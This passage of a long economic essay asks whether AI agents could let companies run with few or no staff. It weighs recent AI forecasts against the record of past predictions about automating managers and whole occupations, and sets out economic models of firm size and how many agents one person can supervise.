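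The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which shortens the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by the evaluation group METR, as something like a lower bound, and using it makes the wait 44 months. The AI Futures Project is somewhat reassured that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gives similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, though they say they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

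They also compared the scenario with events and found that progress was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, is more cautious. Using the model, he got a 70% chance that it would arrive by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments.

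An Automated Coder would be a very capable system, but its arrival would not make the AI company a lean-team company. The test is whether the company would give up its engineers before its agents if it had to choose, and a company that would do so could still keep both. The milestone also covers only one occupation, in the firms that know the most about using agents.

### How the forecasts have done

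Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing real software bugs (forecast 88%, actual 81%) and much too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%).

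In 2026 mathematics became the clearest case of AI moving faster than a forecaster expected. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checks in August the predictions she made in January. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems earned perfect scores. She had given it only a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper, but she considered the milestone reached in spirit. That pace makes an older forecast look cautious. In the summer of 2025, according to *The Longitudinal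 Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

The eighth wave's forecast about time horizons went out of date even faster. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had come in under three weeks. That is a reason for some doubt about the same panel's median dates for eight-hour tasks, which were 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

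AI has advanced more slowly at work that resembles running a business than at mathematics. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence had also given AI an 80% chance of organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food order and the budget. By August she couldn't tell whether any AI had done it, although every component seemed to be available. She had given a 20% chance to a wedding for 100, which was clearly still beyond AI's abilities. The party is a small example of the gap between performing individual tasks and performing a whole occupation. Public evidence may also lag behind what AI can do, because few people would document a party.

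The largest miss in the 2025 survey was an underestimate of AI revenue, which complicates the conclusion that forecasters underestimate capability and overestimate use. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that the survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. Customers bought much more AI than expected, though revenue doesn't measure how much work they handed over to it. The same forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, at 2% against about 0.6%.

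Forecasts of employment and company size in the 2030s have hardly any track record to check. Metaculus reports that events its community rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, but it notes that its questions on labor look further ahead than most. The long forecasts are also not always consistent with each other. The December medians imply that American labor productivity will grow by 2.9% a year until 2030 and by 2.0% a year from then until 2035. Few forecasters would defend that slowdown, which probably arises because 31 people answered for the first date and 42 for the second.

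## Past predictions that machines would manage companies

The deadlines of some old forecasts have passed, so we can check them now, unlike forecasts about companies in the 2030s. In the 1950s, when a large firm might own a single computer, management scholars were already predicting that machines would take over much of managers' work. Texts from 1958, 1960 and 1988 contain claims specific enough to check.

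### What the scholars predicted

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published *Management in the 1980's* in the Harvard Business Review in 1958. They used the new name "information technology" for a combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of making decisions and programs that imitate higher-level thinking. They expected it to let specialists write rules for middle managers' day-to-day decisions, much as industrial engineers had done for factory workers' tasks. Middle managers would follow these rules instead of making the decisions themselves. Companies would need fewer of these managers and give them less freedom. Top executives would take back much of the planning they had delegated, so large companies would become more centralized. The organization chart would look like a football balanced on the point of a church bell, with the top staff inside the football.

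In his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, expected that well before 1985 machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions" in a company. He thought they would match the brain's problem-solving in about ten years but take longer to match human eyes, hands and legs. Langlois (2002) quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

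Simon added that this did not determine how companies would use the machines, which would depend on comparative advantage, meaning where the machines' lead over people was largest. Suppose computers make investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives and handle employees' grievances ten times faster, with equally good results. A firm with limited computer time should then use it for investments and leave grievances to the executives. Simon therefore expected people to move into design, maintenance, personal service and dealing with the unexpected. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had presented a similar view. Once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility than on the economic and other consequences.

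In *The Coming of the New Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker (1988) predicted that in twenty years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. He expected advisory staffs to shrink drastically and teams of specialists to do most of the work. He argued that whole layers of managers acted only as "relays", passing information up and down without making decisions or leading anyone, and that computers could relay information better.

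Drucker's favorite precedent was the British civil service in India, which never had more than 1,000 members and had no middle management. Each provincial political secretary supervised at least 100 district officers through detailed monthly reports. But a far larger number of Indian clerks, policemen and tax collectors worked under those officers. Leaving them out makes the administration look lean, just as leaving out the warehouse does for the furniture retailer.

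### What happened to managers

Official statistics don't show managers disappearing. In the US government's household survey, managers, officials and proprietors made up about 11% of employed people in 1958, and the equivalent group had about the same share in 1980. This category included shopkeepers, who were becoming scarcer, so the share of salaried managers probably rose. Under a new classification, executives, administrators and managers rose from 10.7% of employment in 1983 to about 12% in 1988 and 14.6% in 2000. In 2008, the end of Drucker's twenty-year forecast, the closest category was about 15%.

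These figures cover the whole economy, whereas the predictions were mainly about large companies. Many large American companies did cut middle managers in the 1980s. But if Drucker had been right about the typical large business, smaller employers would have had to add as many managers as the large ones cut, plus roughly eight million more. Some of the rise may reflect inflated titles, since employers can call people managers even if they don't manage anything.

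Drucker's forecast about management layers was more accurate. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied reporting lines at about 300 large American companies from 1986 to 1999. The number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than a quarter, while the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven. If that pace had continued for twenty years, the number of levels would have fallen by a little over a third, well short of the half Drucker forecast. The study covers only the top of each company.

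Information technology does not fully explain this flattening. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf used trade liberalization as a natural experiment and found that stronger competition led firms to remove positions between the chief executive and division managers.

Researchers have only recently been able to study the lower levels of company hierarchies. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) reconstructed the layers of 3,128 American public companies from the online résumés of nearly seven million workers. They ranked jobs by the direction in which people moved between them, then put jobs in the same layer when moves between them looked sideways rather than up or down. The average company had 9.5 layers from 2016 to 2023.

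No comparable figure exists for 1988. Drucker's own example of the waste, a large defense contractor, had 14 layers, of which perhaps six existed only because nobody had asked what information managers needed. Removing all six would have left eight, or 57% of the original number, which is still too many to meet his target.

The average number of layers fell between 2016 and 2023, but only 18% of the companies changed their number of layers, and about three-quarters of those changes were increases. The average probably fell because flatter companies joined the set of public companies or taller ones left. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, argued that the data showed no general trend toward smaller and flatter firms. He was discussing a 2012 article in which Wulf found that flattened companies can have more control at the top. Wulf's finding gives Leavitt and Whisler some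 support.

| Prediction | Deadline | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler: fewer middle managers | 1980s | Cuts at many large firms; no fall in managers' share of US jobs | Right about some large firms, wrong overall |
| Leavitt and Whisler: rules take over routine decisions | 1980s | Software reordered stock and formulas scored loan applications | Largely right |
| Leavitt and Whisler: large firms recentralize | 1980s | Wulf's later evidence of more control at the top | Partly right, but late |
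| Simon: machines can match the brain's problem-solving | About 1970 | No such machine existed | Wrong |
| Simon: machines can do any human job in an organization | Before 1985 | No such machine existed | Wrong |
| Simon: people move to flexible and personal work | 1985 | Growth of services, design and management | Broadly right |
| Drucker: fewer than half the levels of management | 2008 | A fall of over a quarter near the top by 1999 | Right direction, too large |
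| Drucker: at most a third of the managers | 2008 | Managers' share of US jobs rose | Wrong |
| Drucker: advisory staffs shrink drastically | 2008 | The growing official category includes accountants and personnel specialists | Probably wrong |
| Drucker: teams of specialists do most of the work | 2008 | No agreed measure | Can't be scored |

Predictions about the direction of change did better than those with a number or an early date, partly because they are easier to satisfy. Langlois judges that Simon's essay holds up remarkably well, which is fair to its economics but generous to its technical forecasts. Even the economics did not reliably predict what would happen to particular jobs. As an illustration, Simon supposed that computers might be a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then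 employ relatively more stenographers, but stenographers have since almost vanished from offices.

### The DAO, a fund without managers

In 2016 a group of programmers tried to create an investment fund without managers. The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions and runs code that no single party controls. Programmers at the German startup Slock.it wrote most of the fund's code. Between April 30 and May 28, investors bought voting tokens in the fund with about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million.

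Anyone could propose a project to The DAO. A small group of volunteers, called curators, checked who was behind a proposal before the program could pay them. Token holders then voted, and if enough of them took part and a majority agreed, the program paid out the money. The DAO had no board, chief executive or bank account. It automated the fund's administration, but thousands of part-time voters still made every investment decision, so it was not a zero-person company.

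An investor who disagreed with the majority could leave by moving their share into a new fund. The DAO's program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. On June 17 an attacker exploited this order with a program that requested another payment as soon as it received one. The DAO paid each time because the balance had not yet been reduced. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of The DAO's holdings.

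Programmers had publicly described this kind of flaw about a week earlier, but nobody had the authority to pause the fund. Changing its code required a vote, which took at least two weeks. The rules froze money in a new fund for several weeks, which gave people time to step in. Volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers then proposed rewriting the network's shared record to refund investors. Most of the network adopted the change on July 20. A minority refused because they believed nobody should reverse a transaction the code had allowed, and they continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

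The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that the fund's tokens were securities, in part because investors had relied on the managerial efforts of Slock.it and the curators. The fund had advertised itself as having no managers, but in the regulator's view it had them, and it needed many more people to manage it once something went wrong.

### Why cheaper information didn't remove managers

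Drucker was probably right that computers could replace people who only relayed information. But managers did much else, and making information easier to produce gave them more to do. Drucker wrote, for example, that a proper appraisal of a large investment needs six analyses, which would once have taken years of clerical work but which a spreadsheet could produce in hours. Companies had mostly gone without these analyses, so the spreadsheet saved few salaries. It also created work, because someone now had to read and debate the results.

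In her 1988 study of computers at work, which Langlois quotes, Shoshana Zuboff found that companies had already moved the most routine parts of executives' work into new middle-management and office jobs. The executives kept the parts that nobody could write down as rules, and their jobs came to seem more important.

Faster systems also create more exceptions. An assembly line built for square pegs stops when a round one arrives, so the firm employs people to deal with surprises. Langlois calls these people buffers and counts managers among them. At the furniture retailer, software may reorder parasols well until a supplier sends the wrong color and denies it. If the software lets the shop handle ten times as many orders, the shop will have many more such disputes, even if each order is somewhat less likely to go wrong.

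Growth can also hide the savings. Suppose better information lets a regional manager at a chain of stores supervise 20 stores instead of 10. If the chain then grows from 100 stores to 300, it needs 15 regional managers, up from 10. The number of regional managers has risen by 50%, even though each store needs half as much of their time as before.

Managers may also be worth their salaries. Ewens and Giroud find that companies with more layers of management have higher profits relative to their assets, although they have lower revenue per employee and higher overheads. This is a correlation, and it may arise because profitable companies can afford more managers. But pharmaceutical companies added layers after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when they faced a harder problem and expected demand to surge. That fits the idea that firms hire managers to solve problems as well as to pass on messages.

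### Whether judgement changes the result

The computers Drucker wrote about mostly followed rules that people had written in advance. An AI agent can read the parasol supplier's denial, compare it with the order and decide whether to demand a refund or find another supplier. If managers have kept their jobs because machines couldn't handle exceptions, that history is little help in predicting what will happen once machines can handle them.

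This objection is strong. Langlois compares ordinary automation to a railway, which is fast but works only after somebody has laid tracks. Similarly, a company had to simplify and standardize its work before a computer could do it. An agent that uses the same websites, forms and email as the staff needs far less preparation. Langlois also expected machines to stay narrow because simplifying a task would remain cheaper than building a flexible machine. General-purpose models weaken that argument because developers can build the flexibility once and sell it to every company. Simon's argument from comparative advantage also weakens if computer time becomes so cheap that a firm no longer has to choose between using it on investments and using it on grievances.

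However, the early forecasters also thought that machines were about to acquire judgement. In a 1957 lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and his colleague Allen Newell announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create." Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* quotes another passage from the published version, in which they expected computers to reach "the very core of managerial activity," including judgement and intuition. They were extrapolating from a few programs that solved well-defined logical puzzles. Researchers can now test whether AI agents have such abilities by giving them real work, so the early forecasters' mistake is a reason to demand these tests, not to assume that agents will fail them.

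The DAO suggests that judgment would solve only part of the problem. A capable agent might have spotted the flaw in the code and, if it had the authority, stopped the payments. But people later disagreed about whether to honor the rules or rescue the investors, and a cleverer program could not have settled that dispute unless both sides had agreed to accept its decision. Much of a senior manager's work is settling disputes like this one.

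There is some evidence that AI reduces layers of management. Ewens and Giroud find that companies flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI, which economic models predict will happen when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. Their data end in 2023, before companies widely used AI agents, so the effect could be larger now.

The older record is therefore a good reason to expect that when machines take over handling information, companies will shed managers more slowly than forecasters say. It is a much weaker guide to what will happen when machines can handle exceptions. If agents do break the pattern, companies should start to need fewer people to deal with angry suppliers and botched orders, even while their sales are growing.

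## Past predictions that whole occupations would be automated

Forecasts about particular occupations are easier to check than forecasts about managers, because job titles such as "truck driver" have stayed fairly stable and there are counts of how many people hold them. In the best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) covered almost every occupation in the United States and estimated that 47% of jobs were at high risk of automation.

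### How 70 labels became 47%

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers at Oxford University used official job descriptions to label 70 occupations, the ones they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reports that 37 of the 70 got a 1.

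Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases, to extend their labels to 702 occupations. It used nine ratings of each occupation, taken from a government database, that covered abilities they thought machines lacked, such as dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The classifier combined these ratings into a score *f* and converted it into a probability that the occupation could be automated, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Occupations with a probability above 70% held 47% of all jobs.

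To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labeled occupations and compared its answers for the other half with the labels, repeating this 100 times. It scored 0.89 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score shows that the researchers' opinions followed a pattern, but not that they were correct, because the labels used for testing came from the same workshop. Coelli and Borland doubt some of the labels, such as the 1 for accountants and auditors, whose work includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The classifier also contradicted some labels. As American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out, it gave restaurant servers a 94% probability of automation, although the group had labeled them 0.

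The 70% cutoff was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland calculated that a 50% cutoff would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, and a 90% cutoff only 31%.

Frey and Osborne described these jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two," and did not try to forecast employment. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace workers in the high-probability occupations relatively soon. Many readers took the 47% figure as a forecast of jobs that would be lost within a decade or two, rather than an estimate of jobs that could technically be automated by then.

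### The reply that made it 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Their data came from a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their tasks. They used the American answers to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with a worker's tasks and other characteristics, then calculated a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a probability above 70%. The average for the 21 countries was also 9%, with 6% in South Korea and 12% in Austria. Arntz and colleagues think this is because even in high-risk occupations most people do some work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

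Coelli and Borland think the drop from 47% to 9% arose mainly because the survey data distinguish only 39 broad groups of occupations. Suppose one group contains two equally large occupations, with automation probabilities of 95% and 35%. Half of the workers are above the cutoff, but an analyst who has only the group's average of 65% would count none of them. If Coelli and Borland are right, the drop is not strong evidence against the 47% estimate. The 9% also depends on the original 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

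### What happened to the jobs

Employment figures are a better test. Michael Handel (2022) of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of jobs in these occupations grew by 7.5%, slightly more than the 6.6% for all occupations and close to the 7.8% the bureau had projected for them. Within the group, the number of interpreters and translators rose by 49%, while the number of telemarketers fell by 51%. The bureau attributes that fall mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, so even it does not clearly support the forecasts.

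Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities against job growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment in occupations above the 70% cutoff for high risk grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the rest. The number of personal care aides, an occupation rated high-risk, nearly doubled to more than 2 million. The probabilities gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but they added nothing useful once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether the work was routine, as economists had been doing for years.

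The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports a wider gap, using its own risk estimates. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. So forecasters have had some success ranking occupations by risk, but much less predicting how many jobs would disappear.

All these checks ended before language models became widely available, and Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033. Their ranking of occupations may also become less accurate. They expected that for a decade or two computers would be unable to do work that needs creativity or social intelligence, but language models now write advertisements and answer customers' questions.

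### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that "it might be 10 years," according to The New Republic.

Both deadlines have now passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*).

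The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was fairly accurate if it was only about reading images. By 2022 Handel could cite numerous studies in which software matched or beat radiologists at this task, and *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that draft preliminary interpretations. The advice was bad because radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that left the reading to software would lose that payment.

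Some of the software even adds work. Radiologists have to check everything a detection program flags and decide which findings are real, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Case loads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but he still says he was right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. That is a fair summary, but the timing mattered to anyone who took his advice. A radiology residency lasts five or six years, so students who started one in 2016 finished during a shortage of radiologists.

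### Bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines in 1969. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch employed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. These figures imply that the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%, rather than the 35% it would have fallen if the number of branches had stayed the same. Nationally, the number of tellers kept rising, to about 600,000 in 2008.

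Growing demand protected tellers' jobs from the cash machine for decades, but the number of tellers then fell by more than 40%, to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers moved to banking by phone and banks closed branches. People who use tellers to show that automation doesn't destroy jobs usually leave out this later decline.

### Driverless cars and Tesla's factory

Several predictions about driverless cars missed their deadlines. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

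Google's project, now called Waymo, opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, which would take about 3,600 cars if each gave 20 rides a day. Waymo had just paused freeway rides nationwide, after California barred its cars from freeways. Brin's forecast therefore came true about three years late in one city, and Musk's number is still far off. Predictions about drivers' jobs have been less accurate than predictions about the cars. Heavy truck drivers are a standard example in books on automation, but their number grew by 8.9% between 2008 and 2018.

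Musk had also wanted Tesla to build its Model 3 on a line with very few people. One robot was meant to lay fiberglass mats on battery packs but kept failing to pick them up, and Tesla eventually found that the cars didn't need the mats. In April 2018, Musk wrote that "humans are underrated." Tesla had expected to be making 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but didn't reach that rate until the end of June 2018. By then it had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts and set up an extra assembly line in a tent, where more of the work was manual.

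### Four ways of failing

Each way in which these forecasts failed calls for a different correction.

| How the forecast failed | Example | What a forecaster should have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The machine did not work | Tesla's robot for laying mats | Trials of the real task at full speed |
| The machine worked, but firms did not let it replace people | Software that reads some scans as well as radiologists | Who pays, who is liable and what else the job involves |
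| Firms adopted the machine, but demand grew | Cash machines, until about 2008 | How much more customers would buy at a lower cost |
| The forecast was right but late | Driverless taxis | How long it takes to deal with rare situations |

When predicted automation doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the technology fell short or employers didn't want it. In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year. Some commentators then thought fast-food employment could fall by 25% to 50% by about 2030, but it grew by nearly 30% between 2008 and 2018. The machine may not have been reliable enough, restaurant owners may not have wanted it, or both. Rising demand for fast food would also have hidden some of the effect on employment.

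The distinction matters for AI-run companies because better models solve only some of these problems. Next year's model may correctly handle orders that an agent botches today, but if an insurer or regulator requires a human signature, the company will need one until that requirement changes, however good the model is. Growing demand would count against the forecast only if the forecast was about headcount.

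### A base rate, and the trouble with famous misses

A base rate is how often similar predictions have come true, or similar events have happened, in the past. Handel followed 669 American occupations from 1999 to 2018 and found that about one in eight lost more than 45% of its jobs. Telephone operators lost 90%, typists 80% and data entry keyers 66%. Some of the losses came from trade and offshoring rather than machines. These steep declines were most common in small occupations, so the affected occupations held only about 6% of all jobs in 1999.

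Occupations listed as threatened were about as likely to shrink rapidly as occupations in general. Over the same 19 years, 15% of all occupations shrank at a rate of at least 25% per decade. Of the 26 threatened occupations with figures for 2008 to 2018, four (15%) shrank by that much: telemarketers, computer programmers, journalists and surgeons. Handel doesn't attribute any of these four declines mainly to robots or the newer kinds of AI. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because most of their examples were large occupations, which rarely shrink so fast.

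One in eight is therefore a reasonable starting probability for a claim that a particular occupation will lose about half its jobs within twenty years, and it should be lower for a large occupation. This figure is little help in predicting when the first lean-team company will appear, since one company can do without bookkeepers even if others still employ them. It is more relevant to claims that such companies will become common, because whole occupations would then have to shrink.

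The failed predictions by Hinton, Musk and others are a poor basis for estimating how often such forecasts are wrong. People remember Hinton's remark because he was so confident and so wrong. Hardly anyone repeats a correct forecast that word processors would eliminate typing pools, because the outcome now seems obvious. Forecasters would probably have a better record if you started with typists, switchboard operators and file clerks, and looked up what people had predicted for those jobs.

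A fair record would include every forecast made at a given time. Handel's list comes closer to this because he took his examples from a small set of well-known works before checking whether they had failed. Still, people writing about the newest machines tend to choose surprising examples, such as surgeons, and to leave out jobs that are obviously disappearing. The true rate of collapse may also be somewhat higher than one in eight, because Handel could follow only occupations that statisticians defined consistently throughout the period. His count leaves out any occupation that shrank so much that they merged it into another.

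## How few people a company needs, according to economics and company law

Base rates suggest how fast occupations shrink, but not why a company needs people or how many it needs. Economists have several theories of what determines a firm's size, and AI agents change the quantities that all of them depend on. Company law separately sets a minimum number of people, which is lower than most people would guess.

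### Doing the work in-house or buying it in

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could simply buy what they need from one another. The answer, as Mahroum (2025) summarizes it in *Will AI Kill the Firm*, is that markets are costly to use, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work. Managing employees is costly too, so a firm takes on work until organizing one more job in-house costs as much as buying it outside.

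Suppose the furniture retailer needs photographs of a new bench, and a photographer's time costs $100 whether the photographer is a freelancer or an employee. Dealing with a freelancer costs another $50 and supervising an employee costs another $30, so the retailer employs a photographer. If agents cut the cost of dealing with a freelancer to $5 and the cost of supervising an employee to $10, the freelancer becomes cheaper. If those two figures are swapped, the retailer should keep its photographer.

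Coase's theory therefore doesn't predict whether AI will make firms smaller. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes both possibilities. Large firms may benefit most because AI helps them coordinate internally, or small ones may benefit because they gain technology they could not otherwise afford. The theory also concerns who employs people, not how many the work takes. If agents make dealing with suppliers much easier, more companies could outsource as heavily as Medvi does.

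### Passing hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's model of hierarchies, published in 2000, is about the people who remain inside. Workers handle ordinary problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more, so experts spend their time only on exceptions. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a version of this model with two layers. The number of workers *n* that one expert can support satisfies

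*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1

where *z* is the share of problems a worker can solve alone and *h* is the share of the expert's time that each request for help takes up.

Suppose each agent takes one case a day, and each case it can't solve alone takes a tenth of an expert's day. If agents solve 80% of cases alone, one expert can support 50 agents. At 90% the number is 100, and at 98% it is 500. Halving the share of unsolved cases doubles the number of agents an expert can support.

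The expert also becomes less useful. The table applies the formula to a person who can solve 95% of all cases.

| Share of cases agents solve alone | Agents one person can support | Cases solved a day without the person | Cases solved a day with the person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 94% | 167 | 157 | 158 | 1.7 |

When agents can solve 95% of problems themselves, this supervisor adds nothing. So when one supervisor can oversee a very large number of agents, the company may soon have no economic reason to keep that supervisor, at least if their only job is to help agents.

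In their model, Ide and Talamàs find that some firms have no people. They assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, so there are more agents than people can supervise, and some agents have to work alone. These zero-person firms exist alongside firms in which people help agents, firms in which agents help people, and firms that use no AI. In a zero-person firm, any problem the agents can't solve goes unsolved. Competition leaves these firms no profit after they pay for computing.

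All this assumes that AI agents are autonomous, meaning they can do work themselves as well as give advice. If AI can only advise, whether for technical or regulatory reasons, every firm in the model needs human workers, and total output is lower because some computing power goes unused. The least knowledgeable people do better than they would with autonomous AI, because advisory AI doesn't compete with them for routine work, while the most knowledgeable lose the chance to supervise large numbers of agents. Requiring a person to carry out every decision would therefore prevent lean-team and zero-person companies, and could be defended on grounds of equality.

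However, the model leaves out mistakes that workers don't notice. Its workers know when they are stuck, and the firm loses only the output it would have had if they had solved the problem. A real AI agent may order 400 parasols in the wrong color without asking anyone, because it treats the problem as solved. Somebody then has to look for mistakes as well as answer questions, which takes much more time.

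### The weakest step

Other models emphasize how the steps of a job depend on each other. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the everyday example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe. If a job has ten steps and any failure ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 60% of jobs. At 99% per step, it completes 90%.

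This makes the remaining human steps more valuable. The economist David Autor, quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the other steps matter more. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can concentrate on the tasks that aren't automated. Suppose a buyer does two tasks at a quality of 0.8 each, and the value of the result is the two qualities multiplied together, 0.64. A machine then takes over one task and does it at a quality of only 0.75. The buyer now has twice as much time for the other task and raises its quality to 0.95, so the value of the result rises to 0.71. The firm gains even though the machine does its task worse than the buyer did, and the buyer may earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts which add up the risk to separate tasks will exaggerate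 how many people lose their jobs.

Human steps also limit output per person. If one hour of work in every ten still needs a person, that output can rise at most tenfold, no matter how fast the agents are. The furniture retailer could then maintain its sales with four people instead of 40. To run with only its two owners, it would have to reduce the human share of the work to 5%.

Where those human hours fall in the workflow also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can join several steps into a chain that AI carries out, with a person checking only the final result. In the model, the check costs the same however long the chain is. Adding a step makes the chain more likely to fail, but saves a separate check or the work of doing the step by hand.

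In a job with a chain of four steps, a person can check the AI's work after every step or only at the end. Each check takes 15 minutes, and if it finds a failure, the AI redoes that work and the person checks it again. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking every step takes an average of 63 minutes, while checking only at the end takes 18. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking every step takes 120 minutes and checking only at the end takes 240, because nearly every chain fails. Firms should therefore change little while agents are unreliable, then reorganize abruptly when longer chains start to save time. A required human approval in the middle of a workflow is a bigger burden than the minutes it takes, since it splits one chain into two.

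Demirer and colleagues find some evidence for this in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps AI does cluster together more than they would by chance, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI when the neighboring steps do. A language model generated the order of steps in one of their two datasets, but the other, which comes from business processes documented by practitioners, shows the same pattern. The data cover the work AI does today, so they can't show how long the chains will get.

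### How many agents one person can check

Suppose a person has 360 minutes a day for checking, and each agent returns four items a day that take 15 minutes each to check. Each agent needs an hour of checking, so the span of supervision is six agents. If the person checks only one item in ten, chosen at random, the span rises to 60.

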